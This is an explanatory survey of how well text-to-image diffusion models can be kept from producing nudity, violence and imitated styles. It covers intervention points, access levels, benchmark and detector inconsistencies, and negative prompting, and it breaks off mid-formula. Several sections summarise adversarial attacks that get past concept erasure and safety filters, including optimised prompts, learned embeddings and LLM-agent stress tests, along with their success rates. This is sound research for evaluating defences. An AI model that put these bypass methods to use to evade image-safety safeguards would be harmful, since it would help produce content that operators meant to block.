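# Suppressing unwanted images from diffusion models: how reliable it is, and whether it can be done without access to the model

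## Where in the making of an image can one intervene, and what access does each point need?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a machine-learning model that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It begins with random noise and removes noise step by step until an image remains. Developers train these models on collections of captioned web pictures that are too large to vet fully. The models can therefore produce nudity, violence, close imitations of particular artists and other material that their operators do not want to distribute.

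Much of the research on suppressing such material uses one of two model families, Stable Diffusion or FLUX. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, has downloadable weights (the learned numbers that make up a neural network), and researchers still usually test on its early version 1.4. FLUX comes from Black Forest Labs, a German company that former Stability AI employees founded in 2024. Some FLUX versions have downloadable weights, and others are available only through a paid service.

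An operator can try to keep unwanted content out at several points between the prompt and the finished image, but which ones they can use depends on how much access they have to the model. Papers in this field often conflate where one can intervene with what access each point requires. Following one prompt through the system makes the two easier to separate.

### From prompt to picture

When someone types "a fisherman mending a net at dusk", a neural network called a text encoder splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Together these vectors form the text embedding, which in the basic design is the only information about the prompt that the rest of the model receives. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the generator as two functions applied in sequence, a text encoder τ and a generative backbone G, so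 that the image is G(τ(prompt)) with some randomness from the starting noise. If two differently worded prompts have the same embedding, the backbone processes them in the same way.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) set out the core design that Stable Diffusion follows. Its central part, the denoiser, is a network that predicts the noise in a noisy image. To save computation, it works on a latent, a smaller grid of numbers that a second network can expand into a full picture. Generation starts from a latent of pure noise. At every step, the denoiser takes in the current latent, the step number and the text embedding, and outputs its noise prediction. The sampler, the routine that runs the loop, subtracts part of that noise and passes the cleaner latent to the next step. Diffusion models of that time needed between 25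 and 1,000 steps.

The denoiser learns to do this during training. Developers add known noise to the latent of a real image, have the network predict that noise, and adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise they added.

The text embedding enters the denoiser through layers of cross-attention. For each location in the latent, such a layer computes a query vector. For each token of the prompt it computes a key and a value, by multiplying the token's vector with two learned matrices, W_K and W_V. Writing Q, K and V for the collected queries, keys and values, the output is

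softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The product QKᵀ scores how well each location's query matches each token's key. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of these vectors, keeps the scores in a moderate range, and softmax turns them into shares that add up to one. Each location then receives a mixture of the token values, weighted by those shares. Where a net is taking shape, the mixture may draw mostly on the token "net". Because the text enters the denoiser only through W_K and W_V, rewriting those matrices changes how words affect the picture without altering the rest of the denoiser.

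After the last step a decoder expands the latent into pixels in a single pass, and the image is finished.

*FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes FLUX.1 as a rectified flow transformer. This type of network predicts a velocity instead of noise. The velocity is the direction in which to move the latent on its way from noise to image. Text and image tokens also pass through shared attention layers, after which the model discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens. An edit designed for separate cross-attention matrices therefore does not transfer to such a model without modification. Changes to the text encoder transfer more easily, since both the older and newer designs have one. Farashah and colleagues applied the same method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and to version 3.5, which has the newer kind of architecture.

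### Classifier-free guidance

Most of these generators do not use the denoiser's prediction directly. They exaggerate the influence of the prompt by a rule called classifier-free guidance:

guided = unconditional + s(prompted − unconditional)

The *prompted* term is the denoiser's noise prediction given the embedding of the user's prompt. The *unconditional* term is its prediction for the same latent at the same step, given the embedding of an empty prompt. The sampler uses the *guided* prediction, and s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no influence, and at s = 1 the guided prediction equals the prompted one. Larger values are meant to push the guided prediction past the prompted one. For example, if the unconditional prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 and the prompted prediction is 0.3, a scale of 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9.

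The rule comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They trained one network to make both predictions by blanking out the conditioning at random during training. They write the rule as (1 + w) · prompted − w · unconditional. This is the same formula with s = 1 + w, so a guidance strength of 6 in one paper can be equivalent to 7 in another.

The justification comes from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a prompt given a noisy image is proportional to the probability of the image under the prompt divided by its probability under no prompt. The difference between the two noise predictions approximates the direction in which this ratio grows. A high scale therefore favours images that match the prompt unmistakably, but reduces variety. Ho and Salimans note that the difference would be the gradient of a classifier if the predictions were perfect. With a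 real network's predictions, it generally is not the gradient of any classifier, so the derivation motivates the guidance rule but does not guarantee its behaviour.

The unconditional term matters for suppression because it is a second place to put text. A negative prompt uses that place to describe what should not appear, and the guidance then pushes away from that description. Some models don't offer this option. *FlowAlign* (2025) describes FLUX.1-dev as a guidance-distilled model, meaning that it takes the guidance scale as an input and produces an already guided prediction, so the ordinary formula has no separate unconditional prediction to replace. According to the prompting guide from Black Forest Labs, the later FLUX.2 does not support negative prompts.

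### Where a method acts, and what it needs

One can intervene at five points in the making of an image: the prompt, the text embedding, the guidance, the weights and the finished image.

*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) intervenes at the prompt, keeping the user's text and appending a short suffix. A language model proposes continuations, the generator renders an image for each, and a search keeps those whose images look more like known safe outputs and less like known unsafe ones. Soft-prompt methods such as PromptGuard intervene one stage later, using learned vectors in the text-embedding space that need not correspond to any words.

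A simple way to intervene through guidance is to fill in a negative prompt. Some paid services accept one, and AWS's *Stable Image Ultra request and response* documents a field for it in a Stability AI model that Amazon hosts. A more elaborate way is to change the guidance rule itself, as Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) do in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*. At each step, their method, TraSCE, computes noise predictions for the empty prompt, the user's prompt and the negative prompt, and nudges the latent when the last two predictions come close to each other.

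All of these are conditioning-level interventions. They change what the denoiser reads or how the sampler combines its predictions, but leave what the model has learned about images unchanged. Concept erasure changes the weights so that the model no longer produces a named concept. *TEA* does this by retraining the text encoder until prompts that name the concept yield embeddings resembling those of matched harmless prompts. Developers can also retrain a whole model on filtered data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Finally, a classifier can inspect the finished image and block it, as Stable Diffusion's official safety checker does.

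The levels of access form a separate scale. With the least access, a defender can only send a prompt and look at the image. A service may also accept a negative prompt or a seed, the number that fixes the random starting noise. Greater access reaches the text embedding, then the noise predictions and activations (the intermediate values inside the network), and finally the weights. Intermediate access is rare in practice. AWS's list of text-to-image parameters for Stable Image Ultra contains the prompt, the negative prompt, the seed and some format settings, with no way to read or supply an embedding. Someone who can read or supply one has usually downloaded the weights as well.

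| Where it acts | Example | What the defender must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The suffix search of Zhang and colleagues | Prompt and image |
| Guidance, from outside | The negative prompt that AWS documents | An exposed negative-prompt field |
| Text embedding | PromptGuard's learned vectors | The text encoder and its embeddings |
| Guidance, from inside | TraSCE, by Jain and colleagues | Noise predictions and their gradients |
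| Weights | The retrained encoder of Farashah and colleagues | The text encoder's weights |
| Finished image | An image classifier | The image |

As the last column shows, the access required does not rise steadily along the pipeline. The finished image is the point furthest from the prompt, yet checking it requires no access to the model, since any customer can run a classifier on a returned picture. Editing W_K and W_V requires full access to the weights, even though it changes only how words influence the picture and so has an effect similar to changing the prompt. The same is true of retraining the text encoder.

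Guidance has two rows for this reason. Negative prompts and TraSCE intervene in the same formula, but a negative prompt requires only a text box, while TraSCE requires every noise prediction. TraSCE also needs a gradient that measures how a small change in the latent would alter the distance between two of those predictions, and computing it requires running the denoiser oneself.

Black-box methods still differ in how much access they need. Zhang and colleagues call their method strictly black-box, and it uses no parameters, gradients, attention maps or activations. But with default settings, the search renders 180 candidate images for each prompt it repairs, and it limits the computation by giving each candidate only four denoising steps. Some services let the customer choose the number of steps. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]* page shows a setting for it, alongside a guidance scale between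 1.5 and 10. AWS lists neither setting for Stable Image Ultra, so a customer there would have to pay for 180 images at full quality or try fewer candidates. The method also needs 25 safe and 25 unsafe reference images from the target system, and the unsafe ones are slow to collect if the service withholds images that its own filter catches.

### Labels that sound like "black-box"

A suppression method should be called black-box only if it uses nothing beyond the inputs any customer can send and the images that come back. A white-box method reads or changes embeddings, noise predictions, activations or weights. Several popular labels for white-box methods suggest that they are black-box.

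"Training-free" is the most common of these terms. TraSCE involves no training or weight updates, but it still needs access to the inside of the sampling loop. Other papers use the term more broadly. Farashah and colleagues, who divide the field into training-based and training-free methods, put closed-form weight edits in the training-free group because a formula produces the new weights without an optimisation run. Jain and colleagues classify such edits separately from methods that work only during sampling. A reader who sees "training-free" in an abstract therefore cannot tell whether the method changes the model's weights.

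The terms "external" and "plug-and-play" do not reliably indicate how much access a method needs. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) present SafePatch as an external, plug-and-play module, and it does leave the base model unmodified. But the module is a trainable copy of the first half of the denoiser. It reads the same latent and prompt embedding as the original and adds a correction to the noise prediction at every step. A customer of a paid service could not attach it, and Meng, Dong and colleagues assume that the defender has full access to the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues use "plug-and-play" for a module that sits in front of the system and works only on the prompt. Farashah and colleagues call *TEA* "model-agnostic" because it works on different architectures, but whoever applies it must still be able to retrain the text encoder.

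"Black-box" has two meanings in this literature, and it more often describes the attacker's access to the generator than the defender's. Researchers test safeguards with adversarial prompts, which are designed to bring out the content that a safeguard is meant to suppress. An attack is black-box if its designer needed no view of the generator's internals, and white-box if the designer used gradients or other internal signals. *TEA* reports robustness against black-box and white-box attacks, where the terms describe how other people made the test prompts. A defender still needs the encoder's weights to use *TEA*.

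The attacker's access and the defender's access vary independently. Meng and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send prompts to an online model and a developer who has access to its internals. *Patronus* (2025) addresses white-box attackers, who hold the model and can alter it. Zhang and colleagues limit the defender to prompts and images, then test the defence on prompts from both black-box and white-box attacks, the latter designed with more access to a model than the defence has. A paper with "black-box" in its abstract may therefore describe a safeguard that only the model's developer can install. Readers can check this in the threat model, the passage that describes what each side can see and do.

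### Who holds which access

A model's developer has access to everything from the training data to the filter on the final image, and so can intervene at every point listed in the table. Most published methods assume the defender has this much access.

A firm that builds a product on another company's paid service has much less access, and how much varies by supplier. Stable Image Ultra accepts a negative prompt and a seed, and its response shows whether a filter stopped the request at the prompt, an input image or the output image. For the Imagen models, which Google has since discontinued, Google Cloud's *Omit content using a negative prompt* describes the same two fields and a safety filter that can be set to one of three strictness levels. FLUX.2 takes no negative prompt. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes making and editing images from text prompts with gpt-image-2.5, which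 comes in two versions.

Setting the seed fixes the starting noise, so a firm can change one word of a prompt and see the effect. If the noise changes too, the same comparison takes many images. On Imagen, a customer had to switch off the watermark before using a seed.

Services may also rewrite the prompt before the model receives it. According to Google Cloud's documentation, Imagen uses a language model to do this by default and returns the new wording with the image. FLUX.2 offers rewriting as an option, and the response format in OpenAI's *Images* reference includes a field for a revised prompt. If a firm words its prompt carefully to keep something out of the image, the text encoder may still receive different words. The firm can read the new version where the service returns one, and on Imagen it could turn the rewriting off.

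A person who runs open weights on their own machine has nearly as much access as the developer. They can edit embeddings, change the guidance formula or retrain the encoder, which is why academic work on suppression relies so heavily on Stable Diffusion. They can also undo any of these changes, or delete the safety checker from the code, so suppression is optional for them. A company that publishes weights and wants the suppression to last has a harder problem. *Patronus* argues that filters, fine-tuning and cleansed training data all fail to defend effectively against an adversary with white-box access. It instead puts a safeguard into the decoder and tries to make the protection resist further fine-tuning.

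## What would count as reliable suppression, and how is it measured?

Reliability can be measured by how often unwanted images appear by accident in ordinary use, and by whether people who try to produce them can succeed and how much effort it takes. Researchers use different prompts to test these two standards. A method can meet the first and fail the second. For example, a safeguard that anyone can delete from the code may work for an illustrator who never wants to see nude images, but it will not stop someone who wants them and runs the model at home.

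### The prompt sets

The usual test for accidental unwanted images is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts in seven categories, including sexual content, violence and self-harm. The prompts come from users, and nobody tuned them to defeat a safeguard. Jain and colleagues found nudity in 17.8% of the images that undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from I2P. A typical user would probably see nudity less often, because the set leans towards risky subjects.

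For deliberate misuse, most papers use some of four released sets of adversarial prompts:

- Ring-A-Bell has 95 nudity prompts at each of three lengths, which an evolutionary search assembled without access to the generator.
- MMA-Diffusion has 1,000 prompts, also from a black-box attack.
- P4D (Prompting4Debugging) has prompts that its creators optimised, with internal access, against two defended systems: ESD, which retrains the denoiser, and SLD, which alters the guidance.
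- UnlearnDiffAtk has 142 prompts from a white-box attack on models after concept erasure.

### From one image to many

The standard score is the attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues define it as

ASR = (1/|Q|) · Σ 1[image for q is unsafe]

where Q is the set of prompts and the bracket equals one if a detector judges the image for prompt q to be unsafe, and zero otherwise. Each prompt normally gets one image, so the score describes a single try.

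Users can try more than once. If each image has a chance p of showing the unwanted content, the chance that at least one of n images shows it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per image, the chance over 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the chance over 100 tries below 1%, the chance per image would have to be about one in 10,000.

None of the four adversarial sets is large enough to show that. A system that leaks on 3% of prompts would show no leaks on Ring-A-Bell's 95 prompts about 5.5% of the time, so a perfect score there doesn't rule out a 3% leak rate.

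The formula assumes that every try is independent and equally risky, but in practice some prompts fail much more often than others. An average failure rate of 1% could come from one prompt in a hundred that fails every time. Repeating a randomly chosen prompt would then not raise the chance of getting an unwanted image, but anyone who found the bad prompt could keep using it and share it. The average therefore suits the accidental standard, but the worst prompts matter more for the deliberate one.

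### What the detectors count

NudeNet, the usual detector for nudity, finds body parts in an image and gives each a label and a confidence score. Researchers choose which labels count as nudity and the score above which a detection counts, and neither choice is standard. Jain and colleagues used a threshold of 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, as did *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026). *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) used 0.6, and *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) used 0.7. *Erased but Recoverable* counted three labels as nudity, while *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counted nine, including feet, armpits and bellies.

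The choice of labels can reverse a result. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports detections by body part on I2P for a generator that builds images at successive scales and is not a diffusion model. The unmodified model produced 1,042 detections, of which 711 were armpits, bellies or feet. A weight edit called UCE reduced the total to 646, but the count excluding armpits, bellies, feet and male chests rose from 303 to 345.

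For violence and other harms, researchers often use Q16, a classifier that judges whether an image as a whole is inappropriate. Q16 builds on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. To test four defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on images generated from the 931 sexual prompts in I2P. SLD-Max is the strongest setting of SLD, SAFREE filters the text embedding, and RECE, like ESD, changes the model's weights.

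| Defence | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by Q16 |
|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| SAFREE | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| ESD | 3.3% | 15.2% |
| RECE | 2.0% | 18.9% |

The two rankings are exact opposites. This must be partly because Q16 covers more than nudity, but a paper that reported only one detector's results could present either RECE or SLD-Max as the best of the four.

Human checks also find substantial errors in nudity detectors. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports an accuracy of 74.68% to 78.31% for its detector across real and generated pictures, measured as the share of nude images in which the detector found at least one nude element. It therefore missed roughly a quarter of them. On a curated subset where the nudity was easier to see, manual review put the accuracy between 68% and 73.33%.

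NudeNet also produces false alarms. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that it often flags censored or non-explicit images and replaced it with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture. Missed images and false alarms do not cancel out. Suppose a system leaks 1% of the time, and its detector misses a quarter of nude images and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. The measured rate would be about 2.7%, most of it false alarms. For an undefended model that leaks most of the time, the same detector would give too low a rate.

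People do not fully agree on which images are unsafe either. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators label images from I2P prompts as safe, unsafe or uncertain. After the researchers removed the 52 images that any annotator had marked uncertain, all three annotators agreed on 81% of the remaining 510. Small differences between good defences may therefore reflect how someone defined "unsafe".

A detector that only looks for harm can also miss that a defence has damaged the generator so badly that it produces meaningless noise. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) found that NudeNet and Q16 often classify such images as safe. They propose four labels instead of two: safe, partial, full and not relevant. The fourth is for output that avoids the harm only because it no longer shows what the user asked for.

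### Why one model scores 98.7% and 34.1% on "P4D"

Undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an attack success rate on P4D of 98.7% according to Jain and colleagues, but 34.1% according to Zhang and colleagues, although both use NudeNet. Comparing a defended score from one paper with the baseline from the other could therefore greatly overstate or understate the defence's effect.

The set-ups differ mainly in their prompts and detectors. Jain and colleagues used 151 P4D prompts and ran NudeNet 3.4 with a threshold of 0.45 and six labels. Zhang and colleagues used all 451 unique prompts in the release and ran a separately maintained build of NudeNet, but they don't report a threshold.

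Two of the other prompt sets, UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion, help separate these causes. Jain and colleagues used the same NudeNet settings on both as on P4D (though not on Ring-A-Bell), and Zhang and colleagues describe one NudeNet set-up for all four sets. For the same model, the two papers report 69.7% and 67.9% on UnlearnDiffAtk, and 95.7% and 76.7% on MMA-Diffusion. If changing the detector and trimming some duplicates moves those scores by 2 and 19 points, the detector alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 65 points. The choice of prompts is probably the larger cause. The full P4D release may cover more than nudity, since Kil and colleagues use a version called P4D-N as a nudity benchmark.

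The detector probably matters here too. Zhang and colleagues' 34.1% of 451 prompts is 154 unsafe images, and Jain and colleagues' 98.7% of 151 prompts is 149. If the larger set includes the smaller one, and the detectors had agreed, the other 300 prompts would have produced only about five unsafe images. That would be surprisingly few, given that Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged 24.5% of images from the ordinary I2P sexual prompts.

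Other names also cover several prompt lists. Jain and colleagues note that the RECE and SAFREE papers used different versions of Ring-A-Bell and P4D because the original prompts were not yet available. They also could not reproduce SAFREE's full results table, so they reran the method themselves. Attack success rates are therefore safe to compare within one table, where every method was tested with the same prompts and detector, but rarely across papers.

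### Old prompts and purpose-made attacks

Even a carefully run test on a fixed set of prompts can miss failures. An attacker optimises a prompt to make one particular system fail. Reusing that prompt on a different system measures how well the failure transfers, but gives little idea of what the attacker would find by searching again on the new system.

This effect can be large even in undefended models. MMA-Diffusion's prompts succeed 95.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but with no added defences, Jain and colleagues measured only 11.8% on FLUX.1-dev, and Zhang and colleagues 5.4% on Stable Diffusion 3. A safeguard that brought version 1.4 down to 5.4% would look excellent, but switching to Stable Diffusion 3 lowers the rate just as much. Differences in training data may account for some of this, but a low score on old prompts cannot establish that a safeguard is strong. A high score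 is more informative, because it shows that an attacker can succeed with existing prompts.

Xiang and colleagues ran seven attacks on models from which developers had erased Van Gogh's style. A model erased with ESD produced the style for 2% of plain prompts and 6% of Ring-A-Bell prompts. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimise their prompts, raised the rate to 30% and 32%. AdvUnlearn, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, held the rate at 0% to 2% under all five attacks that search for prompts. The rate rose to 44% under CCE, which learns a new embedding for the erased concept, and 68% under TINA+, which recovers the style from existing images without using text.

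CCE and TINA+ need access to the model's internals, so their results matter much more to a company that publishes its weights than to one that offers only a text box. The benchmark *M-ErasureBench* (2025) makes this distinction by separately testing text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents (starting noise worked out backwards from an image).

ESD's nudity scores show a similar but less clear contrast. Jain and colleagues report 9.27% for ESD on the 151 released P4D prompts, while *Erased but Recoverable* reports 87% under P4D. But the latter also reports 44% on plain prompts, so its version of ESD, or its test, gave higher scores even without the attack, and the attack can explain only part of the difference between the two papers.

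Some recent papers make the difference easier to see. Farashah and colleagues report results on released prompt sets separately from results for attacks that optimise with full access to the model. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) gives the success rate before and after an attack optimises its prompts, and the average time the attack took. That time matters for the deliberate standard because few safeguards will hold indefinitely.

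### Stress tests with language-model agents

Purpose-made attacks used to require a specialist. Several groups now use language-model agents, which plan a test, carry it out and revise the plan based on the results. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces STACE, a system that runs ten rounds of tests on each model. In each round, one agent proposes a testing strategy and another criticises its novelty, feasibility and level of detail, both using structured summaries of published research. A third agent writes and runs code that generates ten images, and a detector or vision-language model checks them for the erased concept. A summary of the outcome then goes into the next round.

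Xue and colleagues tried this on ten concepts they had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD. On average, 51.1% of STACE's images showed the erased concept, compared with 45.9% for Ring-A-Bell's search, the best of five comparison methods, and 12.6% for prompts that GPT-5 wrote directly.

STACE's overall lead is modest and uneven. It did best on artistic styles and fictional characters, scoring 90% for Van Gogh against 57% for the next best method. For nudity it scored 67%, behind Ring-A-Bell's 84%, and for violence it scored 20%, behind the 69% of JailFuzzer, an earlier agent-based system. An operator worried mainly about explicit or violent images could not rely on STACE alone.

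It finds a first failure quickly, taking an average of 1.4 rounds against ESD and 3.4 against MACE, the most resistant erasure method tested. The cost was about $0.19 per successful strategy.

However, the ESD models in the main comparison were easier to defeat because Xue and colleagues trained them for only 200 epochs (their unit of training length). *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced ESD, used 1,000 for nudity. When Xue and colleagues trained for 500 epochs, the share of strategies that produced at least one failure fell from 68% to 39%. STACE also starts with a copy of the model and can write code to run on it, so its results do not directly show what a paying customer could achieve with prompts.

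Each strategy had ten images in which to succeed. If each image had succeeded independently at the rate measured for its concept, about 96% of strategies would have succeeded at least once, rather than 68%. About 8% of strategies never ran properly, which explains part of the gap. The rest suggests that leaks cluster, with some strategies working repeatedly and others hardly at all.

Language models can also write attacks that read like normal text. Zhang and colleagues re-implemented one such attack, APT, which appends a fluent suffix to a prompt, and ran it on the I2P sexual prompts. NudeNet's detection rate rose from 24.5% to 38.5% on undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 5.2% to 11.9% with SLD-Max, but only from 2.0% to 2.7% with RECE. Q16's detection rate fell on all eight systems they tested, so using Q16 alone would have suggested that the attack made the images safer.

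### What suppression costs

A generator that returned a grey square for every prompt would have an attack success rate of zero. Papers therefore also report what a defence does to harmless requests, usually with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. One common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

An image-recognition network converts a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones into lists of features. The μ terms are the average features of each set, the Σ terms are their covariances, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the two sets look more alike overall. The CLIP score measures how closely each image matches its caption. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the two.

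These figures can show when a defence suppresses images by damaging the model. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a method called Unlearn-Saliency scored zero on every adversarial set, but its FID was 44.2, compared with 16.7 for the original model.

They can also miss serious damage, because COCO captions rarely describe anything close to the erased concept. Jain and colleagues' method, TraSCE, left FID nearly unchanged at 17.4 when set to suppress nudity. When they used it to suppress one object class at a time, a classifier's accuracy on images of the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 55.8%. Chatthee and colleagues found that existing methods can preserve general COCO content while harming images of concepts close to the target, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama, so they test 50 other celebrities. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) also checks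 for the opposite problem, where a model no longer draws a "vehicle" but may still draw a "car".

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) combines leakage and image quality in one score. It converts the attack success rate to 1 − ASR/100 and FID to 1/(1 + log(1 + FID)), then takes their harmonic mean, which is meant to penalize a method that does badly on either. At realistic values, the FID term dominates. With natural logarithms and an FID of 17, a model that never leaks scores 0.41, and one that leaks on half of all attack prompts scores 0.34. The separate figures would be much more informative to an operator choosing between those two models.

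## Does telling the model what not to draw work?

Someone who wants an empty night sky can prompt for "a night sky without stars" or, if the system accepts negative prompts, enter "stars" as one. Writing the exclusion into the prompt often fails, even on recent models. A negative prompt works much better against accidental nudity, but adversarial prompts still often bypass it.

### Negation inside the prompt

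A diffusion model doesn't treat the word "without" as a special instruction. If the prompt asks for a sky "without stars", the token "stars" still enters cross-attention, and parts of the sky can draw on it much as if the prompt had asked for stars. The exclusion works only if "without" changes the embedding enough to reverse this effect, which it rarely does with the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a nineteenth-century gentleman "without a mustache", whom the model almost always draws with one.

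Better encoders help only partly. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) reports that, on prompts of the form "A without B", two replacement encoders trained on negation left out B much more often than Stable Diffusion's original encoder, but produced A less often. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (*NegT2IBench*, 2026) put another replacement, NegationCLIP (*Know "No" Better*, 2025), into Stable Diffusion 1.5, and accuracy on their benchmark rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. A larger language encoder does not solve the problem either. FLUX has one, but Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, 2024) found that it still tended to draw things that the prompt excluded, such as a pink elephant. The training data probably contribute to the problem too, since captions mostly name what a picture shows.

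Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven models with matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". An image passed only if it showed the cup. Nine of the eleven models did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. For colours, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%, while for "near" and "far from" it barely changed. Of all the statements that failed, 41.5% failed because the image showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was a poor predictor of accuracy on negated ones. FLUX.2-dev did best on the single positive statement, but Janus-Pro-7B did best on the negated one.

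Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) included commercial models in their tests for *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. They generated one image from a prompt that asked for something and another from a prompt that excluded it. They then had three recognition models score how clearly the thing appeared in each image, and subtracted the second score from the first. A result of 1 would mean perfect suppression, and 0 no effect. FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 all scored 0.038 or less, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09. The recognition models' scores averaged only about 0.64 even when the prompt asked for the thing, so a result near 1 was out of reach, but the commercial models' results are still low. The test did not cover OpenAI's newer gpt-image-2.5.

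Naming a thing to exclude it may even make it more likely to appear. Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, write that a prompt for a scientist who is not wearing glasses sometimes produces glasses more often than a prompt for "a scientist". Gautam and colleagues found almost no cases where something appeared under a negated prompt but not under a prompt that asked for it. The two findings are compatible because Gautam and colleagues did not compare negated prompts with prompts that left the thing unmentioned. An operator deciding whether to add "no weapons" to every request needs that comparison.

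### The negative-prompt rule

A negative prompt avoids the problem of negation by putting the unwanted thing in a text of its own, where "stars" can keep its ordinary meaning. The exclusion then comes from arithmetic. The usual rule is classifier-free guidance with the negative prompt's prediction in place of the unconditional one:

guided = negative + s(prompted − negative)

With a guidance scale s of 7.5, the guided prediction equals 7.5 × prompted − 6.5 × negative. Suppose one direction in the latent corresponds to a potted plant. The prediction for a living room prompt might have a component of 0.3 in that direction, and the prediction for the negative prompt "potted plant" a component of 1. The guided component is then 7.5 × 0.3 − 6.5 × 1 = −4.25, which points away from the plant. Where the two predictions agree, the guided prediction equals them, because the weights 7.5 and −6.5 add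 up to one.

Some researchers use the name "negative prompting" for a slightly different formula. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the prompted prediction minus a fixed multiple of (negative − unconditional). Two papers can therefore report different scores for "negative prompting" on the same model and both be correct.

Guo and Du compared a negative prompt with negation inside the prompt on one model, Qwen-Image. Their 200 test cases are deliberately hard, because the unwanted thing is usually an essential part of the wanted object, such as the wheels of a bicycle. The model left out the unwanted part in 10% of images with negation in the prompt and in 19% with a negative prompt. The negative prompt may have contributed little to the 19%, since another model scored 19.5% with no negative guidance, partly because some of the prompts imply the absence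 with words like "empty".

### Timing

Ban, Wang and colleagues studied when a negative prompt starts to act in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 denoising steps (*Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, 2024). They mapped each word's cross-attention, which shows where in the picture the word has influence. In a picture of a woman, the attention for "glasses" settled on her face within the first four steps when the word was in the prompt, but did not reach her face until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt.

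This delay follows from the rule, because at every step the denoiser makes one prediction from the prompt and another from the negative prompt, and the two are combined only afterwards, by subtraction. The negative prediction therefore contains no direct information about where the woman will be. The glasses in it can line up with her face only after the face has begun to form in the latent that both predictions start from. Across ten pairs of prompts, the influence of an unwanted object in the negative prompt peaked at around step 5. The influence of adjectives such as "rusty" levelled off at around step 10, because the object they describe, such as a coin, has to take shape first.

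According to Ban and colleagues, a negative prompt removes an object when the two predictions place it in the same spot and the subtraction cancels it. Between steps 4 and 7 in one successful case, the negative prompt's attention reached the place where a potted plant was forming. In a failed case, it arrived at step 8, when the object was nearly complete, and only fine details changed.

Starting early can cause a different problem. Ban and colleagues found that if "glasses" was in the negative prompt for only the first three steps, the finished picture could contain glasses that would not have been there otherwise. They call this reverse activation, and explain it in three stages, using a tower against a clear sky:

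1. The sky is still almost uniform, so subtracting a faint tower leaves a faint tower-shaped mark.
2. Training pictures show clear skies and complete towers, but few blurred outlines. The denoiser's prediction therefore shifts towards completing the tower, and the negative prompt holds this back only while it is active.
3. Predictions change slowly from step to step, with a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% over the first 25 steps. When the negative prompt stops, the shift towards a tower continues with nothing to oppose it.

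A test of the second stage on five pairs of prompts, with ten seeds each, showed the expected shift. A user who leaves a negative prompt on throughout will not normally see reverse activation, but the early steps can still disturb the picture's layout.

Ban and colleagues therefore apply the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. In a test on captions from six datasets, with GPT-4V as the judge, this version stayed closer to the original picture than an always-on negative prompt in 83% of comparisons. However, it removed the object in only about 54% of cases, compared with 63% for the always-on version. (The table's caption swaps these two figures, but the reported ratio of 85% fits only this reading.) This trade-off suits someone tidying up a picture but makes the method worse for suppression, and even the always-on version left more than a third of the objects in place. Changing the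 text partway through also requires control of the sampling loop, which an ordinary negative-prompt field does not provide.

### Constant strength

An ordinary negative prompt uses the same scale whether or not the unwanted thing is anywhere near appearing. Koulischer and colleagues derived what the strength should be instead. If c is the unwanted content, the probability of generating an image x should be proportional to

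p(x) · (1 − p(c | x))

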